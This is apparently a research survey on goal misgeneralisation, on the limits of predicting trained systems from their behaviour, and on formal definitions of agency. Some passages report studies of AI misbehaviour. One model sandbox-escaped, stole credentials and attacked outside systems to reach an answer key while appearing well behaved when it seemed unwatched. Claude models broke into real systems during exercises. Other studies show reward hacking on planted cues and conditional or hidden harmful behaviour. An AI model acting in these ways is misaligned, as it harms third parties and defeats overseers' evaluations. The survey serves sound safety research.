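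## How far does behaviour in training predict behaviour in a new environment?

Some of the clearest evidence about what trained systems pursue comes from experiments that change one feature of the environment after training. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so the networks couldn't rely on a few memorised routes, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the networks still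 got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. It differs from a capability failure, in which the system gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

The networks went to the end of the level, but they might have been heading for the wall there or simply moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the player went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The training method also produces a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had therefore produced two components that tracked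 different things, and neither component tracked the coin.

One of their maze experiments closely resembles the lever grid. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the network kept running to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the network then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although training had not favoured colour over shape. A third task rewarded opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the network collected all of them before it opened the last chest, including ones it didn't need.

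Their formal definition uses the agent-or-device comparison. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment while its moves there are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. The definition gave sensible results on a small grid (lower scores again mean a better explanation). A policy that kept going to the goal's old position scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. One that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. In training, both would have taken the same path, which scored 5.7 as an agent and 20.8 as a device. The memorised route therefore looked like the pursuit of a goal until the starting point changed, much as the reflex policy looks goal-directed when the walls are in column 2.

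More varied training helps. Random coin positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation in CoinRun. In the maze, where the cheese was spread over a region near the corner, the network relied on location until that region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such shifts by the fraction $\alpha$ of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy, and the larger fraction $\beta$ of levels that do so in use. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

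In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the system already does the corresponding task well there. A system misgeneralises if it could do the intended task in a new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, and which ones fit depends on the setting, so they accept that a system has no single "revealed objective". That makes goals relative to an environment, but testing the system in more settings may reduce the dependence, because each extra setting can only shorten the list of goals that fit in all of them.

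In one example, which arose without anyone designing it, a network had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that did so. When the partner visited them in a wrong order, the network still followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though its input included the penalties it was receiving. In another example, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was given ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When it was then asked for 6 + 2, which contains no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

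A third example shows why a test may need to run longer than the training episodes. The system had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed any monster that hit them. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the system often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. By destroying the monsters, it had created a situation it rarely met in training, and a 25-step test would have missed the problem. A system trained on 100-step episodes had encountered grids without monsters during training and behaved correctly.

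Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to misgeneralise, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. All of these systems, unlike the seeking policy, were also visibly pursuing something in training, and the change of environment only showed what they were pursuing.

### Language models in unfamiliar situations

The closest language-model equivalent of CoinRun is an experiment in Jia and Wu's *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026). They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. Every training answer was right, so "solve the question" and "choose the option with the note" fitted the data equally well. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 16% for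 models trained without notes. Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "Reward" followed the note as reliably. An instruction to ignore the note made almost no difference in the two models they tested it on.

The same models answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly without any note, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed their dependence on it. As in CoinRun, exceptions in training had a large effect. On a second set of questions, one model followed a misplaced note 94.6% of the time if the note had always been right in training, and 5.3% of the time if it had been right only half the time. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result with answer positions, in which a model whose correct training answers were all labelled A learned to pursue that position. The rule "choose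 the option with the note" could describe a device well, and Jia and Wu caution that depending on a cue does not show that a model has an internalised goal.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model with hidden bad behaviour. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, with equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, but training had selected the Alice character, which refused questions labelled B.

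They explain this with a simple model of training, in which the system is a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Let $r_i$ be the average training reward of policy $i$ and $\bar r$ the average reward of the whole mixture. If $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$ and training adjusts each $\eta_i$ in the direction that increases reward, then

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

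Policies that earn less than the best eventually lose their weight. Among policies that tie for the best reward, the one with the largest initial weight pulls further ahead. On the lever grid, the idle, reflex and seeking policies earn the same training reward. If they were the only candidates, every $r_i$ would equal $\bar r$ and training would not change their weights. If there were also a worse policy, such as wandering about, most of its weight would go to whichever of the three began with the most. Because staying idle and waiting for a lever earn the same reward, the initial weights determine which one training favours in this model.

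Real training runs are similarly sensitive to things the reward does not measure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, repeated the same kind of training several times, rewarding only correct final answers. The resulting models differed far more in whether they admitted a failed attempt than in accuracy, and tiny rounding differences during training could change this behaviour. Safety results for one model may therefore not hold for another trained in the same way.

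In other experiments, harmful behaviour depended on context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code with deliberate security flaws. On standard questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were harmful, even when flawed code made up 90% of the training data. When the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python code, which resembled the flawed examples, 22.3% of answers were harmful with only 20% flawed code in the training data. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the problem, although the model looked safe on the standard questions.

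*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports the result closest to a dormant goal. The researchers trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks in which they knew that cheating could earn rewards. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It had never launched an unauthorised attack before this training. Yet it appeared well behaved in evaluations where nothing was obviously grading it or where misbehaviour would not have earned a high reward, and the researchers found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong. An obvious grader plays much the same part for this model as the lever does on the grid.

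OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other objective. The two could behave identically as long as approval protected that objective.

A system's goal can also change when it continues from a history it would not have produced itself. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock-trading job while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. The researchers scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that served the assigned goal) to 1 (none of it). Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0. The other models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B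 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, in which the assigned goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

A system tested on its own encounters only the histories its own actions lead to. Menon and colleagues found the failures in other histories, which a system could easily encounter if it took over another system's work.

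### What perfect training data would leave open

Could enough training data solve the problem? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows exactly how likely each outcome was after each decision in training. The system has a world model, meaning information about how its actions change the environment, and it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer cannot see the world model but assumes that the system is grounded, which means that for every decision $d$, its world model gives each outcome the same probability as the training environment does.

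Bellot and colleagues call the system weakly predictable in the changed environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every world model that fits the data. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. The table gives two world models, A and B. Each entry shows first whether a patient recovers with treatment 0, then whether the patient recovers with treatment 1.

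| Patient type | Natural level | In training (A and B) | Level fixed at 1, model A | Level fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Models A and B both fit all the training data, and both predict that treatment 1 works better in training. With blood pressure fixed, a system that used model A would still choose treatment 1, expecting it to work for 80% of patients, compared with 20% for treatment 0. A system that used model B would switch to treatment 0, expecting it to work for 80% of patients, compared with 40% for treatment 1. An observer can't tell from the training data which model the system uses.

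The same table gives the limits on what the observer can infer. Fixing the level changes nothing for patients of types 1 and 4, who were already at level 1 and make up 40% of the total. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one, which adds 0.4 and 0.2 to their respective recovery rates. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at level 1, so in a world model, all of them may recover or none. Treatment 1's recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, and treatment 0's anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. At worst, treatment 1's rate is 0.4 below treatment 0's (0.4 − 0.8), and treatment 0's is 0.8 below treatment 1's (0.2 − 1.0), which gives the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8. Because neither bound is above zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

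The general theorem compares the worst case for one decision, $d$, with the best case for another, $d^*$. Let $z$ be the value that the change fixes, $c$ whatever the system knows about the case, and $Y$ the utility, between 0 and 1. For each decision $d$, the observer needs three numbers from training: the probability $a_d$ that $c$ and $z$ occur together, the average utility $m_d$ when they do, and the probability $b_d$ that $z$ does not occur. The observer can rule out $d^*$ if and only if some $d$ satisfies

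$$\frac{a_d\,m_d}{a_d+b_d}>\frac{a_{d^*}\,m_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}{a_{d^*}+b_{d^*}}$$

The worst case gives a utility of 0 to every outcome that the data leave open, and the best case gives it a utility of 1. Write $P_d$ for the training probabilities after decision $d$. If the system knows nothing about the individual case and $Y$ is either 0 or 1, both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

$$P_d(z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(z,\,Y=0)-1>0$$

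For treatment 1 against treatment 0, this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 again. When the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit all the data but disagree about $d^*$, so more data of the same kind would not help.

The simpler condition shows how common a situation must be in training before an observer can learn much from training about behaviour in that situation. If $z$ occurred in less than half of the cases after every decision, the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and the observer cannot rule anything out. With the recovery rates in the example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if level 1 occurred naturally in more than two thirds of patients. For something as rare in training as a lever, the worst case is close to −1, the lowest possible value.

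The bounds are this wide partly because blood pressure and recovery may share hidden causes, so the patients who happened to be at level 1 may not be typical. Experiments reduce this uncertainty. A further theorem gives tighter bounds for systems grounded in several environments, each with some of the relevant variables deliberately fixed. Developers would therefore learn more by setting variables themselves than by observing whatever values happen to occur.

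The main theorem assumes that grounding is exact, that the system always chooses the best decision according to its world model, and that the observer can see the utility being maximised and knows precisely what has changed. Bellot and colleagues relax each of these assumptions. The table gives the worst case for each treatment relative to the other.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
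|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's probabilities are slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues its own idea of recovery, which holds in at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| An unknown cause has raised the share of patients at level 1 from 40% to 90% | −0.55 | −1.00 |

If the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the worst case is −1 for both treatments, regardless of the data. A system that notices only large differences in utility is also harder to predict, because one decision must beat another by some margin $\lambda$ rather than by any amount above zero. Knowing which variables share hidden causes tightens the bounds.

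The third row of the table is the most relevant to dormant goals. The original theorem assumes that the observer is uncertain about the system's beliefs but knows its goal. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to the measured utility, both bounds fall to −1. A developer who suspects a dormant goal is in nearly the same position, because good scores in training do not show how much the system values a lever it has never seen. The theorem also does not cover the reflex policy, which does not choose by expected utility.

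### How much a clean test can show

Real tests also have a limited number of trials. Suppose that harmful behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance that $n$ trials are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For a system that people use a million times a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

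In the earlier mix, where one grid in a hundred has a lever, a random sample of 300 grids has about a 5% chance of including no lever. The reflex policy reaches the lever on only 0.1% of grids, so a tester would need about 3,000 grids for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

All of this assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the situations the system will meet in use. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then sampled 100 answers to each test question. When the user mentioned being bored on a road trip, none of the answers was harmful, so the true rate for that question is probably below about 3%. When the user mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. The road-trip result was correct, but sampling more answers to that question would not have revealed the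 higher rate for fishing trips.

Developers with far larger samples also struggle to predict behaviour in a new environment. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work found no other incidents as serious. Yet when Anthropic recreated a similar exercise, the model from the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its tests before release had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent how a system will behave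 in use is an open research problem.

Even a test that matches how a system is used today may not match how it is used next year. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and any of them can change later. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that illustrates the problem. Training it on tasks marked 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Matching the test distribution to actual use also helps little if the situation that matters is extremely rare, and it can be infeasible to find a hidden trigger only by querying the system.

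## Can a system be read as an agent without knowing which world it is in?

The result of each test so far depended on the environment the system was put in. Another approach is to consider the system alone and look for beliefs and goals that would make its behaviour rational. The beliefs don't have to be true. Someone waiting at a bus stop on a route that closed yesterday is behaving sensibly if they believe a bus is coming, and an observer can explain the waiting without checking whether the route still runs.

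### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a Moore machine, a system whose output depends only on its internal state. In state $m$ it outputs $\omega(m)$, and when it receives an input $i$ it moves to a new state $m'$, possibly at random. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows how the machine works inside, and they admit this is a strong assumption. They ask whether the observer can consistently give the machine's internal states a meaning, whereas Orseau and colleagues asked which of two hypotheses better predicts a system's actions.

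The meaning comes from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the state of its surroundings directly. A POMDP has a set of hidden states $h$, a reward function $r(h,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $h$, and a rule $\kappa(h',i\mid h,a)$ that gives the probability that the action leads to hidden state $h'$ and input $i$. None of this needs to exist physically, and the machine never receives the rewards. The observer then chooses an interpretation map $\psi$. For each internal state $m$ of the machine, $\psi$ assigns a probability $\psi(h\mid m)$ to each hidden state $h$, and these probabilities are the belief that the observer attributes to the machine when it is in $m$.

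The reading has to satisfy a condition on beliefs and another on actions. For beliefs, whenever an input $i$ takes the machine from $m$ to $m'$, the belief attached to $m'$ must be the one that Bayes' rule gives:

$$\psi(h'\mid m')=\frac{\sum_h \kappa(h',i\mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h\mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''}\kappa(h'',i\mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h\mid m)}$$

For actions, each output must be optimal given the attributed belief. Let $b_{a,i}$ be the belief that follows from belief $b$ after action $a$ and input $i$. The best achievable value then satisfies

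$$V^*(b)=\max_a\left[\sum_h b(h)\,r(h,a)+\gamma\sum_i P(i\mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,i})\right]$$

and $\omega(m)$ must be an action that reaches this maximum when $b$ is the belief attached to $m$. Biehl and Virgo propose using the word "agent" for the machine and the POMDP together.

A machine that controls an awning over a terrace is a simple example. It has two internal states, R after the input "rain" and D after the input "dry", and it opens the awning in R and closes it in D. Suppose an observer interprets the machine as an agent in a world with two hidden states, rain and dry weather. Each input correctly reports what the weather has just been, and the weather then stays the same with probability 0.9. An open awning earns a reward of 1 in the rain and −1 in dry weather, and a closed one earns 0. The observer interprets R as the belief that rain has probability 0.9, and D as the belief that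 it has probability 0.1.

If the machine is in R and the input is "dry", the weather was dry, which had probability 0.1. The probability that it was dry and then turned to rain is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that it was dry and stayed dry is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The new probability of rain is therefore 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, which matches the belief attached to the machine's next state, D. The other three transitions work the same way. Since the awning doesn't affect the weather, the best output is the one with the higher immediate reward. Opening it gives an average reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in R and −0.8 in D, so the machine's outputs are optimal and the reading is consistent.

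Another reading is also consistent with the machine's behaviour. Suppose that the weather changes with probability 0.9 at each step, and that an open awning earns 1 in dry weather and −1 in rain. After the input "rain", the probability of dry weather is 0.9, so opening the awning earns an expected 0.8, as before. The same machine can therefore be read as keeping rain off the terrace in a world of settled weather or as providing shade in a world of changeable weather. *Math for AI safety* makes the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both a goal and a world model from behaviour, because many pairs fit.

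Some attributed worlds don't fit the machine. Suppose the weather never changes and the sensor is right 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, one report of rain should raise the probability of rain to 0.8, and a second should raise it to 0.94. But the machine is in R after each report, and R can stand for only one belief. So the observer has no consistent reading in this world unless they treat the machine as completely certain from the start. Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating and leave approximate reasoning out of their definition. In their example, the internal state can be any number between 0 and 1, and this number is the probability of one of two hidden states. An input that rarely accompanies that hidden state moves the number from 0.5 to 0.12, as Bayes' rule requires.

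Whether such a reading exists depends only on the machine. If someone moved the awning controller into a showroom and fed its sensor random signals, both readings would still hold, because the beliefs only have to be consistent, not correct. Even a machine with no outputs can have a reading in which its internal states influence a hidden world.

This independence has a drawback when an input has probability zero in the attributed world. The updated belief is then undefined under Bayes' rule, and the condition on beliefs allows the machine to move to any internal state. Biehl and Virgo consider this reasonable, since a reading should have no implications for situations it rules out. But an observer could read the seeking policy as acting in a world where levers never appear. That reading could fit everything the policy did in training and still not predict the trip to the lever.

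### A world and a goal in one object

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) drops the internal states and works only with outward behaviour. It describes a policy as a transducer, which assigns a probability to each possible output and, after producing an output and receiving an input, becomes another transducer. This is equivalent to a policy defined over histories, but the step-by-step form makes it easier to follow how attributed beliefs change.

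The counterpart of the policy is a teleo-environment (from the Greek for "end" or "purpose"). This is a transducer that runs the other way, taking the system's actions and returning its inputs. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system never receives. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\tau$ the teleo-environment, the probability of this satisfies

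$$S(\pi,\tau)=\sum_{a,s}\pi(a)\Big[\tau(s,\text{success})+\tau(s,\text{nothing})\,S(\pi',\tau')\Big]$$

where $a$ is the action, $s$ is the input, and $\pi'$ and $\tau'$ are what the policy and the teleo-environment become after that exchange if it brought no success. The sum adds the chance of succeeding now to the chance of succeeding later. If no policy has a higher $S$ than $\pi$, an observer may attribute to the system the beliefs and the goal that $\tau$ describes. The real environment does not appear in the definition.

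The attributed beliefs have to change in an unusual way. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to place X, or fails and leads to place Y, and the system can't tell the two places apart. Action A brings a second success in X, but only action B brings success in Y. Ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9, which favors A. But if the system is in X, it has already succeeded and its next action doesn't matter. Choosing B raises the total chance of success from 0.9 to 1, so a system with an optimal policy behaves as if it were certainly in Y.

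McGregor and colleagues use the term "value-laden filtering" for an update based on the system's actions and inputs that also assumes the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they prove that a policy that is optimal for a teleo-environment stays optimal after any possible exchange of actions and inputs if the teleo-environment is updated this way. An observer can use ordinary Bayesian updating instead by attributing to the system a slightly different world, in which success can happen only once.

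The theorem can fail for systems with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. If the driver continues past each exit with probability $p$, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of $\tfrac14$ at $p=\tfrac12$. Always turning and always continuing both fail, so the best policy without memory is random. The driver's policy is the same at every exit, but the best action changes from "continue" at the first to "turn" at the second, so no sequence of beliefs updated by value-laden filtering can match the policy.

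### Why every system passes

This way of reading systems as agents excludes none of them. McGregor and colleagues describe a teleo-environment called "doom", in which success never happens. Every policy has a success probability of zero there, so every policy is optimal, including a rock's. Anyone can therefore attribute to any system the beliefs of an agent in a hopeless situation.

A stricter requirement is that the policy be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible for exactly the deterministic policies, those that never choose at random. To show that every deterministic policy qualifies, they construct a world for it in which all inputs are equally likely. Each step succeeds with probability 3/4 until the system departs from what the policy would do, after which no later step can succeed. The policy fails for $n$ steps in a row with probability $(1/4)^n$,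 so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing before its first success. One that departs at the first step, for instance, can succeed only at that step, with probability 3/4.

No policy that chooses at random can be uniquely optimal, because its success probability is an average. If a system tosses a coin and then follows either $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$, its success probability is $\tfrac12 S(\pi_1,\tau)+\tfrac12 S(\pi_2,\tau)$, and at least one of the two does as well or better alone. (The absent-minded driver escapes this argument only because memoryless policies are the sole competitors.)

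McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which look for signs of agency in behaviour. If every deterministic policy is the unique solution to some problem, then being a solution does not distinguish one system's behaviour from another's. This objection holds against any method that weights all problems equally. It is weaker against a method that gives more weight to simple goals, because the testing world contains a complete copy of the policy and so its description is at least as long as the policy's. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real system by such a world would often be useful. They list the lack of any way to rank readings as a crucial gap in their framework, and suspect that limits on memory and computation may help to fill it.

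Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reach a similar result for regulators, systems that keep something within acceptable limits. Take every pair of a system state $x$ and an environment state $y$ that counts as acceptable, and suppose that some non-empty set $R$ of these pairs is closed, meaning that a pair in $R$ always leads to another pair in $R$. When the system is in state $x$, the observer can attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

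$$\psi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in R\}$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs update consistently with whatever the system does and senses, so every successful regulator can be read as having a model of its environment. The theorem covers even a doorstop, which has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the house is. Systems differ in how much their attributed beliefs vary with their state; a detective's belief, for example, narrows with each clue. Virgo and colleagues think much more could be said about this difference, but they do not yet offer a way to measure it.

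### The three policies written out in full

A transducer, like any complete policy, specifies the responses to pictures with a lever, so the idle, reflex and seeking policies are three different transducers. If the seeking policy has a fixed rule for choosing between equally short paths, all three are deterministic, and each is the unique solution to its own testing world.

A more natural reading of the seeking policy is that it aims to reach a lever. Let the attributed world include a lever with probability $q$, and let success mean standing on it within eight moves. As before, assume that the lever is always reachable in that time and that the memorised sequence works on a tenth of the grids that have one. The seeking policy then succeeds with probability $q$, the reflex policy with probability $q/10$, and the idle policy with probability zero. The seeking policy therefore ranks first for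 any positive $q$, and all three tie if $q$ is zero.

McGregor and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a world has only one optimal policy, every input must have a positive probability at each point the policy might reach. Otherwise, changing the policy's response to an impossible input would produce another optimal policy. None of the three policies can therefore be uniquely optimal in a world without levers. The seeking policy isn't uniquely optimal in the lever world either, because an open grid has 70 equally short paths and all behaviour is equally good on a grid without a lever. An observer can have a reading that determines every move but explains nothing, or one that explains the trip but leaves some moves open. The second is far more useful to a developer who is worried about the lever.

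McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the whole policy, or at least has a model of it. A developer who holds a trained network is closer to this position than someone who only watches it work, because the developer can feed it any input, including ones that the training environment could never produce. On the grid, this might be enough to learn the whole policy. A tester who checked a thousand layouts a second could cover all 8,388,608 layouts with the start and the lever in their corners in under two and a half hours. Larger systems have too many possible inputs to check this way. A language model that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. A tester therefore has to guess most of the policy from a sample, and, as Bellot and colleagues showed with the two medical models,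 even perfect data from training may not determine how a system behaves in a new situation.

### Is agency in the system or in the description?

If every system can be read as an agent, agency may belong to the description rather than the system. Abel and colleagues argue for a similar view. Each of the four choices in their reference frame corresponds to a property they consider essential to agency.

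One property is individuality, a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a learning system built on a neural network, the boundary could include every layer and the random number generator, or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can differ between the two. The usual mathematical definitions do not determine what counts as the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that, under these definitions, swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

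A system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify, while a wall falling under a wrecking ball does not, since the energy came from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as the source depends on which variables the causal model includes. On the grid, in a model with only the lever and the system's final position, the lever would be the cause of the trip. If the model also included a variable for the policy, the policy could be a source.

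The third property is normativity, or having goals. Abel and colleagues remark that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is always zero fits any behaviour, as does the assumption that the system is doomed whatever it does. We therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

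The last is adaptivity, which means that the system's inputs affect what it does. A fixed policy that maps each state to an action, such as the seeking policy with its detours round walls, looks adaptive because it responds differently to different states. By another standard it never adapts, because it always responds to the same state in the same way.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. The argument shows that an observer has to make choices. Their claim that these choices are arbitrary is harder to accept, because some choices lead to better predictions than others, and they suggest predictive power as a way of choosing. The argument from boundaries is weaker than the rest. Choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about, so two observers who draw different boundaries may be asking about different systems.

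*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that readings from outside vary with the level of agency the observer assumes and leave out how an action begins. It proposes instead that an agent determines its own actions through laws that apply only at a coarse-grained level, where many microscopic states count as one. Agency would then be a property of the system. But someone still has to decide which microscopic states to group together, and Abel and colleagues could reasonably call that choice part of a frame.

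Observers can use a measure that depends on a frame to make predictions that turn out right or wrong. Speed depends on a frame, for example, and drivers use it to work out when they will arrive. An observer who thinks the system on the grid has the goal of reaching the lever predicts that it will go round a new wall, while one who thinks it is following a memorised sequence predicts that it will walk into the wall. Adding the wall shows which of them predicted better, though they may still disagree about whether the word "agent" applies. Virgo and colleagues insist that an observer has to choose the boundary, the goal and the account of how the system achieves it, but they also hold that the patterns that make a reading possible are real properties of the system. They suggest scoring readings against each other, or studying every possible boundary and goal at once.

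For a safety test, the simplest answer is to choose the frame in advance and publish it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines such a test for intention, in which the tester names a set of goal states and a class of policies for comparison. A system shows evidence of intending to reach those states if no policy in the class is more likely to reach them from the system's current state. If the goal is the lever and the class contains the idle, reflex and seeking policies, then the reflex and seeking policies both pass when the walls are in column 2, but only the seeking policy passes when the walls are in row 2.

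The definition needs to count only situations in which some policy in the class does worse than the best. Otherwise, if walls block every path to the lever, all three policies have a probability of zero of reaching it, and so all of them show evidence of intention. This is the doom problem again. The result also depends on which policies are in the class. Without the seeking policy, a version of the reflex policy that reached the lever on one grid in ten could still be the best available, and so be mistaken for a lever-seeker on those grids.

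Results obtained in different frames are not directly comparable. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to stated choices about what to observe and for how long, and compares systems only when those choices match. Two laboratories that used different goal states or comparison policies could get different results for the same system even if neither made a mistake. Publishing the frame also makes omissions easier to find. If the goal was the lever but none of the test grids contained one, a reviewer can see from the published frame why the seeking policy passed as harmless.

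## Does an agent change its policy when its actions have different effects?

A system can bring about a result without that result being the reason for what it does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

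*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Testing this requires comparing what the system would do in several environments where its actions have different effects, so its behavior in a single environment cannot show whether it is an agent.

They see two advantages over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. Their test doesn't count behaviour that suits a goal by accident, like the rock's. It also works for a system that makes only one yes-or-no choice, whose behaviour is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal wouldn't make the description any shorter.

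### Mechanisms and policies

The mathematics comes from structural causal models, a standard way of describing what affects what. Each variable $V$ has an equation

$$V=f_V(\mathrm{Pa}_V,\varepsilon_V)$$

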